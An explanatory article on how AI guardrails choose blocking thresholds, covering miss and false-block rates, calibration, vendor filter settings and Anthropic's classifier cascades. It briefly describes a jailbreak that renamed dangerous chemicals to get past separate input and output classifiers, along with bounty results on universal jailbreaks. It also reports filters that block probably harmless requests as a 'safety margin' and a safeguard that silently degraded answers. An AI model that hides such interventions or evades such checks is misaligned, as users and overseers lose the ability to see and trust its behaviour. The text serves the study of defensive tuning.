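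ISO/TS 15066, an international specification published in 2016, gives a formula for the minimum distance between a robot and a person. The formula adds the distance the person could walk before the robot stops, the distance the robot travels while its safety system reacts, and the distance it then takes to stop. It also adds allowances for sensor error and the person's reach. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the formula uses an assumed 1.6 metres per second.

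Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, its safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and it then stops in 0.3 seconds over 15 centimetres. The separation is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres, plus the allowances. At half the speed and with the same deceleration, the separation falls to 0.49 metres, plus the allowances. The standards body sets the formula and the assumed walking speed, but the company installing the robot can reduce the distance by slowing the arm.

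Developers sometimes loosen a system because it intervenes too often. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's developers, worried about false alarms, had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second after it detected a hazard. At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 18 metres in that time. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving.

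## Where an AI guardrail sets its blocking threshold

Uber's developers accepted later braking in return for fewer false alarms. Developers of AI guardrails face a similar trade-off when they choose the score at which a guardrail blocks a request or answer.

### From text to a score to a block

Many guardrails are language models trained to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Before a language model writes a word, it computes a raw score, z, for every word it could write. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which describes a guardrail platform with an adjustable threshold, turns the raw scores of the two answers into a number between 0 and 1:

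p = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

The guardrail blocks a text if p, the probability it assigns to "unsafe", reaches the threshold. With raw scores of 3 for "unsafe" and 1 for "safe", the softmax function gives a p of 0.88. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 blocks that text, and one with a threshold of 0.9 lets it through.

Some guard models output only a one-word verdict, which *TWGuard* (2026) describes as a fixed threshold. Choosing the verdict with the higher raw score amounts to a threshold of 0.5. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) also compare guard models at 0.5, and point out that developers often don't know the ratio of harmful to safe requests, which they need to tune the threshold well.

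Operators may be unable to tune the blocking threshold of a guard model that reasons in words before it answers. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of one such model's scores were practically 0 or 1. At a threshold that blocked only 1% of safe content, the model caught about a tenth of the harmful content it had caught before.

### Miss rate and false-block rate

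For a guardrail, the miss rate is the share of harmful requests it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of safe requests it blocks. Suppose a developer tests a guardrail on 100 harmful and 1,000 safe requests and gets these results:

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Safe requests blocked (of 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
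| 0.7 | 20 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 4 |

Changing the threshold doesn't change a request's score, so raising it can only reduce the number of harmful and harmless requests the guardrail blocks. To block more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, the developer needs a classifier that separates the two better.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested language models as content moderators on about 1,400 examples, half of them harmful. Llama-3.1-8B missed 7.7% of the harmful content and flagged 84.8% of the harmless content. Gemma-2-9B missed about as much, 7.5%, but flagged 27.2% of the harmless content. OLMo-2-7B flagged 9.8% of the harmless content but missed 54.1% of the harmful content. GPT-4.1 mini did better than Gemma-2-9B on both measures, missing 5.7% of the harmful content and flagging 24.9% of the harmless content.

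All four of the guard models built for moderation that Hu tested raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models did on average, but one of them, ShieldGemma, missed half of the harmful content. Its policy covers only four types of harm, so many of these misses were content it was not designed to catch.

### A filter in front of a small language model

These tests measure the classifier alone, but *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, November 2026) measures what reaches the user. Jev is a commercial model that returns a probability for any yes-or-no question a developer writes. In the study, it filtered prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model that rarely refused harmful requests on its own.

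The 970 prompts came from two public collections. AdvBench supplied 520 harmful requests. XSTest supplied 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to choke an opponent in judo.

The study compared three set-ups. In the first, the language model worked without a filter. In the second, Jev blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more. In the third, which was tiered, Jev blocked prompts that scored 0.9 or more and passed those below 0.3. For scores in between, the language model wrote an answer, and Jev scored the answer without seeing the prompt.

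| Set-up | AdvBench answered | XSTest unsafe answered | All harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 67.1% | 89.0% | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter at 0.5 | 0.4% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered filter | 0.6% | 18.5% | 5.6% | 4.0% |

The filter made a large difference, although not every "answered" prompt produced harmful help. The study counted a prompt as answered if a keyword search found no refusal in the response. When one of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts, 34 contained harmful content and six were safe.

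The tiered filter sent 8.1% of all prompts to the second check. That check blocked 13 answers, of which seven were harmful and six were not. Without it, the tiered filter is simply an input filter with a threshold of 0.9, so the study also shows what happens as the threshold of a single filter rises:

| Input threshold | Harmful prompts answered | Safe prompts refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
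| 0.765 | 4.6% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 6.5% | 1.6% |

With its threshold at 0.765, the single filter refused as many safe prompts as the tiered one and answered fewer harmful ones, 4.6% compared with 5.6%. At those settings, the second check provided no benefit beyond what a better threshold could. After Cognetti and Krishnamachari tuned all three of the tiered filter's thresholds, it answered 3.9% of the harmful prompts at the same refusal rate. That was five fewer of the 720 harmful prompts than the single filter answered, but they measured it on the same data they had used for tuning.

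Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the share of harmful AdvBench prompts answered from 0.4% to 1.0%, and the share of unsafe XSTest prompts answered from 7.5% to 21%. A developer who tested only on AdvBench would therefore conclude that the threshold hardly matters. AdvBench prompts scored 0.98 on average, so few lay near any of these thresholds. The unsafe XSTest prompts averaged 0.87 and the safe ones 0.14.

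### How many blocks are correct

At a threshold of 0.5, Jev blocked 698 of the 720 harmful prompts (96.9%) and 24 of the 250 safe ones (9.6%). The language model refused three more safe prompts. Nearly all of Jev's blocks were correct, partly because about three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful.

Suppose a filter blocks 97% of harmful requests and 9.6% of safe ones, and one request in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 97 of the 100 harmful ones and about 9,590 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only about 1% of its roughly 9,687 blocks stop a harmful request.

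In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful,

share of blocks that are correct = π(1 − miss rate) / [π(1 − miss rate) + (1 − π) × false-block rate]

The safe XSTest prompts are written to sound dangerous, so a filter should do better on ordinary traffic. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how much more often guard models block harmful prompts than safe ones. For one model, the gap was 22 percentage points with deliberately difficult safe prompts and 87 with ordinary ones. For another, the gap rose from 71 to 80. The next table therefore varies the false-block rate as well as the share of harmful requests, with the miss rate fixed at Jev's 3.1%.

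| Harmful requests | Correct blocks at a 9.6% false-block rate | At 1% | At 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 49% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a filter must be 999 times as likely to block a harmful request as a safe one for half of its blocks to be correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, derives this kind of limit for any yes-or-no classifier. Jev already blocks nearly all harmful requests, so almost all the improvement in its share of correct blocks has to come from blocking fewer safe ones.

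Developers rarely know exactly what share of requests is harmful, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on fraud defences, recommends reporting results for a range of plausible shares. It also suggests checking only high-stakes moments, such as a large money transfer, where attacks make up a larger share of cases.

### Rules for choosing the threshold

Developers use several rules to turn test results into a threshold, and the rules can disagree widely. For the invented guardrail with 100 harmful and 1,000 safe test requests, five common rules give five different thresholds:

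| Rule | Threshold | Miss rate | False-block rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest score of any known harmful example | 0.1 | 0% | 30% |
| Highest Youden index | 0.3 | 3% | 10% |
| Lowest cost, if a miss is five times as bad as a false block | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Highest F1 | 0.7 | 20% | 1.5% |
| False-block budget of 1% | 0.9 | 45% | 0.4% |

With a **false-block budget**, the developer decides what share of safe requests the guardrail may block and takes the lowest threshold that stays within it. *An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) describes this as letting as few attacks through as possible while blocking at most a share α of safe messages, typically 3%. The rule limits false blocks on the safe examples the developer used to set the threshold, but it doesn't limit missed attacks.

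Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, shows how a budget for false alarms can fail. To catch planted instructions that spread from one AI agent to the next, the guardrail in the study flags replies that share a lot of text with the records an agent has read. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 11 of 19 replies that passed on a working instruction but also flagged 70 of 192 legitimate replies. Xiao then raised the threshold until the guardrail could flag at most three of 192 other legitimate replies, a budget of under 2%.

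For new kinds of request, the guardrail still flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies but now caught only one of the 19 harmful ones. When calibrated the same way for a second agent model, it flagged 69 of 192 legitimate replies. Many legitimate tasks asked the agent to quote or reuse a text, so users wanted the reply to overlap heavily with it. No overlap threshold can distinguish these replies from ones that spread an instruction.

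Cognetti and Krishnamachari also tested a budget on new data. Using 60% of their data, they chose a threshold that refused at most 10% of the safe prompts. On the remaining 40%, the filter refused 14% of the safe prompts and answered 2.8% of the harmful ones. The tiered version did no better, and its tuned thresholds left no prompts for the second check. The remaining 40% included only 100 safe prompts, so 14 refusals are still consistent with a true rate of 10%, but chance cannot explain Xiao's 69 of 192.

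**Maximum F1.** F1 combines the two kinds of error into one number:

F1 = 2 × harmful blocked / (2 × harmful blocked + safe blocked + harmful missed)

F1 is calculated from counts instead of rates, so the threshold that maximizes it depends on the mix of safe and harmful requests. If the invented test had contained 100 safe requests instead of 1,000, with the same error rates, the threshold with the highest F1 would have been 0.3 instead of 0.7. A threshold that maximizes F1 on a balanced test set can therefore block far too many safe requests when almost all traffic is safe.

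The best threshold also depends on what the developer measures. For Jev, it was 0.60 when Cognetti and Krishnamachari scored the filter's own decisions on harmful prompts, and 0.74 when they scored the complete system and averaged F1 over harmful and safe prompts.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlexGuard*, set the threshold for a guard model that rates risk from 0 to 100 by trying every threshold on a small labelled data set and keeping the one with the highest F1. To test what happens when a platform changes its definition of harm, they applied a strict, a moderate and a loose policy to the same prompts. Although they chose a new threshold for each policy, the F1 of an existing model, Qwen3Guard, fell from 83 under the strict policy to 67 under the loose one, while that of their own model fell from 84 to 78. Their model was trained on scores that reflected how severe the harm was,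 so raising its threshold was more likely to let through the milder cases first.

The Youden index is the share of harmful requests blocked minus the share of safe requests blocked. It doesn't depend on what proportion of requests are harmful, because it uses only rates. However, maximising it gives the two rates equal weight, so when one request in 1,000 is harmful, missing one harmful request counts as much as 999 false blocks. That weighting may be right for requests that could lead to mass casualties, but it is much too strict for mild insults.

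Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (*Beyond Red-Teaming*, 2026) applied this rule to three classifiers they had trained to detect toxic text. They compared it with a stricter rule that sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example.

A developer can set the threshold at the lowest score among the harmful examples in their collection, so that the guardrail blocks all of them. For new harmful examples from the same source, the average miss rate is then at most 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of examples in the collection. This limit follows from the ranking argument behind conformal calibration. However, one unusual example with a very low score can make the guardrail block almost everything.

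In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.5 as a reviewer to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model reads. They set the reviewer's blocking threshold at 0.053, mainly to avoid misses. It missed none of the attacks in the calibration data but blocked 98.6% of the safe inputs.

Kezins and colleagues also looked for gaps between the known examples. They enclosed a classifier's internal representations of 10,000 toxic texts in one or more boxes and calculated the lowest possible score inside them. For all three classifiers, the boxes contained points that scored below the threshold under both the Youden rule and the stricter one. The team could not turn these points back into text, so some may not correspond to anything a person could write. Still, a threshold that blocks every known example is not guaranteed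 to block every point among them.

A developer can assign a weight to each type of error and choose the threshold with the lowest weighted total on a test set. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does this for small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini models. The weights are 5 for the miss rate, 2 for false blocks on safe examples that resemble harmful ones, and 50 for false blocks on data sets that test for overtriggering.

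The weights of 5 for misses and 50 for false blocks apply to rates, not counts, so the higher weight on false blocks does not necessarily favor convenience over safety. If the overtriggering data resemble ordinary traffic and one request in 1,000 is harmful, one miss still counts as much as 100 false blocks.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, used a threshold to decide when a human checks a language model's moderation decision. They estimated the cost of a check from reviewers' time and pay, and the cost of an error from the business lost when customers leave. A check cost about 64% as much as an error, and the best threshold on held-out data was close to 0.5.

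A rule that weighs misses against false alarms gives the best result only for the chosen weights and the mix of requests in the test. Hu used a similar calculation to choose between models. When 5% of the content was harmful and both errors counted equally, the best choice was OLMo-2-7B, which misses half of the harmful content but raises few false alarms. If a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, then by Hu's error rates Qwen2.5-32B is a better choice than OLMo, because it misses only 8.7% of the harmful content.

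### What a score of 0.9 means

A guardrail's score is calibrated if it matches how often requests with that score turn out to be harmful. Of all requests that score 0.9, for example, 90% should be harmful. If the score is calibrated, the developer can calculate the cheapest threshold without a search. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × cost of a miss ≥ (1 − p) × cost of a false block

If a miss is five times as bad as a false block, the blocking threshold should be 1/6, or about 0.17, provided that scores match the true probability of harm. The search on the invented guardrail gave 0.5 for the same weighting because the guardrail's scores overstate that probability. Only 10 of the 35 test requests that scored between 0.5 and 0.7 were harmful (29%), as were 7 of the 67 that scored between 0.3 and 0.5 (10%).

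A score that is accurate in a test can be wrong in use if harmful requests are rarer in use than in the test. In the invented test, 55 of the 59 requests (93%) that scored 0.9 or more were harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful in use and the error rates stay the same, 55 harmful requests and about 400 safe ones in every 100,000 will score 0.9 or more. A request with such a score then has about a 12% chance of being harmful.

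The usual measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the guardrail's decisions into groups by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share of correct decisions, and average the differences. On public benchmarks, Lek and colleagues measured an error of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for their own model, or average gaps of about 14 and 9 percentage points. They also found that Qwen3Guard made wrong decisions with more than 90% confidence considerably more often than their model did.

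All six general-purpose models in Hu's main test were overconfident. A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a number T fitted on labelled data. The fitted T ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A score of 0.9 becomes 0.69 with T = 2.7 and 0.56 with T = 9.0. Temperature scaling reduced the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.

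Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged and keeps all scores in the same order, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. For any other threshold, the developer has to convert the threshold along with the scores, or the guardrail will block a different set of requests.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a guardrail useful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a guardrail that gives every request a score of 0.001 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* (ICLR Blogposts) likewise argues that decisions about individual cases depend on how well a model separates them.

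Lan and colleagues tested Jev on 47,611 examples, most of them prompt injections. Jev's developer had trained it to give calibrated probabilities, yet its calibration error was 0.54. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 64.9% of the attacks, compared with 3.1% of the harmful prompts in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study. The calibration error partly reflects the unusually high share of attacks, which made up 88% of the examples. The miss rate does not depend on that share, so the difference between the studies must come from the kind of attack and the question the developers asked Jev.

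Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier built to detect such attacks, missed 93.2% of them at the same threshold. Temperature scaling made its probabilities much more accurate but did not change the miss rate.

Lan and colleagues then tried sending the inputs with the most uncertain scores to the GPT-5.5 reviewer. To bring the overall miss rate down to 1%, they had to send the reviewer about 92% of all inputs, whichever classifier scored them first. The combined system blocked between 41% and 46% of the safe inputs, largely because the reviewer's own threshold was very low.

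## Guardrail settings in deployed AI products

Companies that sell access to language models usually let developers choose a guardrail's threshold from a few named levels instead of entering a number. They also run filters whose thresholds developers can't change.

### The levels developers can choose

Three large providers offer almost the same set of filter levels but measure different things. Google's filters for programs that call Gemini models rate how likely a text is to be unsafe (*Safety settings*). Microsoft's rate how severe the content is (*Configure content filters*), and Amazon's rate how confident the classifier is that the text is harmful (*Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*).

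| Ratings the filter blocks | Google (probability) | Microsoft (severity) | Amazon (confidence) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low, medium and high | Block most | Low | High |
| Medium and high | Block some | Medium | Medium |
| High only | Block few | High | Low |
| None | Off | Off | None |

"High" is the loosest active setting at Microsoft and the strictest at Amazon. Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about which direction is stricter. It correctly explains that High flags only the most severe content, but labels the setting "most restrictive". Microsoft's configuration guide advises developers to start with restrictive settings by choosing higher severity thresholds, then adjust downward. A developer who followed this advice literally would start with the loosest active setting and tighten it.

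Google's adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers these models safe enough without them for most uses. Protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, stay on at every setting.

Microsoft's default setting, Medium, blocks hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm of medium severity or higher, in both prompts and answers. In Microsoft's examples for hate speech, "I hate you! You are so stupid" has low severity and passes, while a statement that old people should not be hired has medium severity and is blocked. Any customer can change the level, but only approved customers can turn these filters off or have them label content without blocking it. A separate filter for jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, is on by default, and any customer can turn it off. The filter for malicious instructions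 hidden in documents is off by default.

Amazon's guide explains the levels but gives no default. According to *AWS > Bedrock > Guardrail > Settings*, a page by the cloud-management software company Turbot, Amazon's console defaults to Medium for harmful content and High for prompt attacks. Developers can set different levels for prompts and responses, or choose to detect harmful content without blocking it.

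A filter that blocks text based only on the probability that it is harmful can let through severe content if the classifier is unsure about it. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability rating than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second sentence more severe. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes another version of the service that by default uses both probability and severity ratings and blocks a text if either reaches the chosen level. Given the same ratings, this version blocks at least as much as one that uses probability alone.

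Developers of AI agents also have to choose where to apply the filter. Microsoft's guardrails can check the user's request, the data an agent sends to a tool, the tool's reply and the final answer. An agent's guardrail completely replaces that of its underlying model, so if a developer gives an agent a violence filter only for requests and answers, violent content can pass to and from its tools unchecked. Each checkpoint delays the agent by about 50 to 100 milliseconds.

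### What the products catch

None of the three guides gives a miss rate or false-block rate for any level, so developers have to rely on their own tests or on outside benchmarks. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples from eight fields, including finance, law and cybersecurity. They collected over 150 safety policies, generated texts that broke specific rules, and rewrote those texts as safe ones on the same topics.

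Their main results give recall, the share of harmful examples that a guardrail catches, and F1. Recall alone says little, because a guardrail that flags everything has perfect recall. But if the test has equal numbers of safe and harmful examples, as this one was designed to have, the definition of F1 can be rearranged to give the false-block rate:

false-block rate = 2 × recall / F1 − 1 − recall

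The table applies this formula to seven of the guardrails. The estimates are approximate, since averaging over types of risk could shift them.

| Guardrail | Finance: harmful caught | Finance: safe flagged (estimate) | Cybersecurity: harmful caught | Cybersecurity: safe flagged (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0% | cannot be calculated | 1.8% | 3–12% |
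| Omni moderation API (OpenAI) | 9.1% | under 1% | 46.9% | 12% |
| Bedrock Guardrail (Amazon) | 53.0% | 12% | 79.7% | 19% |
| Aegis Permissive (NVIDIA) | 32.0% | 1% | 64.1% | 3% |
| Aegis Defensive (NVIDIA) | 60.9% | 1% | 80.8% | 8% |
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 86.0% | 4% | 90.0% | 22% |
| LlamaGuard 2 (Meta) | 82.8% | 74% | 86.2% | 10% |

The two Aegis versions show the usual effect of a stricter setting. In cybersecurity, the defensive version caught 17 percentage points more of the harmful examples than the other version and flagged about 5 points more of the safe ones. In finance, it caught nearly twice as many harmful examples with almost no increase in false alarms.

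Other differences have little to do with the threshold. Azure's main filters cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, but not financial fraud, so a stricter level would probably not have caught much more of it. LlamaGuard 2 caught nearly as many harmful finance examples as Granite Guardian, but apparently by flagging most finance texts, harmful or not.

Kang and colleagues conclude that guardrails tend to avoid false alarms by letting more harmful content through. Most of the finance results fit this pattern, but LlamaGuard 2's do not. The safe examples are deliberately similar to harmful ones, so false alarms should be less frequent on ordinary traffic.

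### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published unusually detailed measurements of its own filters. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. They mainly target help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

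In Anthropic's automated tests, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, a net increase of about 19 refused conversations, which was not statistically significant. The classifiers also increased computing costs by 23.7%.

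These classifiers checked the prompt and the answer separately, so an attacker could ask the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavourings", and the answer would look harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. They then reduced the compute it needed in two steps.

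People who were offered bounties tried to break each system with a single method that would work on eight questions about such weapons. In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. A universal jailbreak in this test is an attack that did so for all eight.

| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Universal jailbreaks found | Real traffic refused |
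| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older design, separate checks | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost between the last two systems is much clearer than the gain in robustness. If the production system had been as vulnerable as the cascade, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Finding no universal jailbreak is also weak evidence that none exists. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

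Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals after Anthropic added classifiers to a model, and the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the production system flagged during a month-long trial on real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues' figure for the older design is 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The exchange classifier and the cascade refused less often than the production system.

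To limit false blocks, the researchers set the thresholds for the older design and the exchange classifier so that each system refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. They then used red-teaming, or attempts to break the system, to measure how much protection each one gave at that threshold.

### Cheap screening before an expensive check

The two-stage cascade runs a small classifier on every exchange and a larger one only on those the small one flags. A false alarm in the first stage uses some extra computing but does not affect the user, so its threshold can be much stricter. Cunningham and colleagues set it to flag the vast majority of known attacks and applied the 0.1% budget only to the second stage.

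The average cost per exchange is

c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ is the cost of the second, and e is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. In the cascade, the first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Taking c₂ as 1, the average cost was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43, more than three-quarters of it from the first stage.

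The production system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activity Claude already produces while writing an answer. The probe adds almost no computation and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average computation falls to about 0.055 times that of running the second stage on every exchange. This is an eighth of the computation the cascade uses, matching the reduction Cunningham and colleagues report. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier and refuses only about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

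The risk is that an attack the first stage misses never reaches the second. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe alone missed roughly 1.4% of attacks with its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, which matters less if a second check follows.

Whether a cascade saves money depends on how well the cheap check separates attacks from ordinary traffic. The cheap checks that Lan and colleagues tested would have saved almost nothing, because they had to escalate about 92% of inputs. However, most of those inputs were attacks, which are rare in Anthropic's real traffic.

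Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar system at OpenAI, in which the first stage detects a topic instead of an attack. A fast classifier decides whether a text concerns biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute checks the texts that do. The first classifier would flag a student's question about cells, but the student would still get an answer if the second passed it. Google has disclosed its Gemini probes' error weights, which the previous section describes.

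### A weaker model in place of a refusal

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with new filters because it considered the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology too risky to offer without them. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead and the user got a notice. The same happened with suspected distillation, the large-scale copying of a model's abilities to train a competitor.

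Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and said it had tuned them to be cautious. This figure includes both correct and false blocks. It is also hard to compare with the 0.05% of queries above, because one session can contain many queries. If every session had 20 queries and each was equally likely to trigger the filter, a 5% rate per session would mean about 0.26% of queries.

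Anthropic's external testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. An outside partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. These tests suggest a low miss rate for known attacks but do not measure the rate for new ones.

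A weaker answer is usually less of a problem for a legitimate user than a refusal, so the developer can set a stricter threshold. In the earlier example with calibrated scores, where a miss was five times as bad as a false block, the threshold that minimized expected harm was about 17%. If an answer from the weaker model is only a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, that threshold falls to about 4%.

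The calculation assumes that a correct block prevents all of the harm. Falling back to a weaker model prevents only the extra harm that the stronger model could have caused. Anthropic found that Fable 5 with the classifiers on performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Safety on flagged requests therefore depends on the weaker model's safeguards and abilities.

Fallbacks still caused problems for legitimate users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5, because the system refused some test prompts or sent them to the older model. Anthropic's current help page, which also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2, lists exceptions to the fallback. For example, if a user tries to extract the model's reasoning, the system blocks the request and does not offer another model's answer.

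### Changes after launch

Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards several times in the model's first two months. The first change concerned requests about developing advanced AI models, such as designing systems to train them. At launch, according to documentation quoted in Willison (2026), the safeguard made Fable 5's help with these requests less effective without notifying the user, instead of falling back to another model.

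Within days, Anthropic announced that it would make these interventions visible and use the same fallback as for the other topics. In the statement Willison quotes, the company explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. An invisible one could be narrower, with very few false blocks, which had allowed a faster launch. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff". A low false-block rate did not make up for leaving affected users unable to tell when the filter had acted.

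The second change tightened the cybersecurity filter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June when the government lifted the controls, describes a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Anthropic's tests had found that older and weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. By that account, the classifier prevented little additional harm in exchange for the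 extra false blocks, though it did close a gap that had worried the government. The model returned on 1 July.

Anthropic describes its strictness as a "safety margin". The classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. The company made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In July, Anthropic published the four categories it uses:

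| Category | Example | Intended response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit for a security test | Block until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging or installing security updates | Allow |

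Anthropic's safety margin is a range of requests, not a distance in metres like a robot's. The company has not published the margin's size or a calculation of how large it needs to be.

The third change loosened the biology filter. At launch, the filter blocked almost all biology questions from reaching Fable 5, because Anthropic had not yet trained a more precise classifier and did not want to delay the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that an update cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. For the update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmful biology, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go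 to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

The update both moved the boundary and improved the classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the new version still generally triggers for harmful and dual-use research, but publishes no miss rate for either version. It is therefore unclear how much of the 85% came from the improved classifier and how much from accepting more risk.

According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe reads Opus 5's activity on every request and passes suspicious requests to a second check. Requests that the system flags as cybersecurity risks go to Opus 4.8, but this happens less often than with Fable 5.

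Google loosened the default for its developer filters in stages. An earlier version of its guide listed "Block some" as the default for all categories. A later version listed "Block none" for most categories on newer stable models, and the current one lists Off for Gemini 2.5 and later. Google says the models themselves have become safe enough. The change makes the model's training the main safeguard, instead of a filter with an adjustable threshold.

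### Looser limits for verified users

Some providers vary the limits by user. Microsoft, for example, requires approval to switch off content filters. Anthropic offers selected organisations that defend software and infrastructure access to Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. For Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic also considers what it calls account trust signals.

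Verifying users can justify a looser threshold for the same classifier, because harmful requests should be rarer among verified users. If they are 100 times rarer, a score that means a 10% chance of harm in general traffic means only about a 0.1% chance for this group.

Verification also gives the provider information that the text of a request may not contain. A security tester and a criminal can ask for the same exploit in the same words, and a text classifier gives both requests the same score. Anthropic notes that the difference lies in who is asking and with what authority. A provider that knows who the user is can tell the two cases apart, if the verification is sound and nobody else gains control of the account.

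## Guardrails that look ahead over many steps

Most of the guardrails described so far judge a request or an answer by its text. An AI agent also acts, for example by buying goods, editing files or steering a vehicle, and a series of actions that each look harmless can end in harm. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting such agents with the kind of switching filter that engineers use on robots.

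### A margin measured in outcomes
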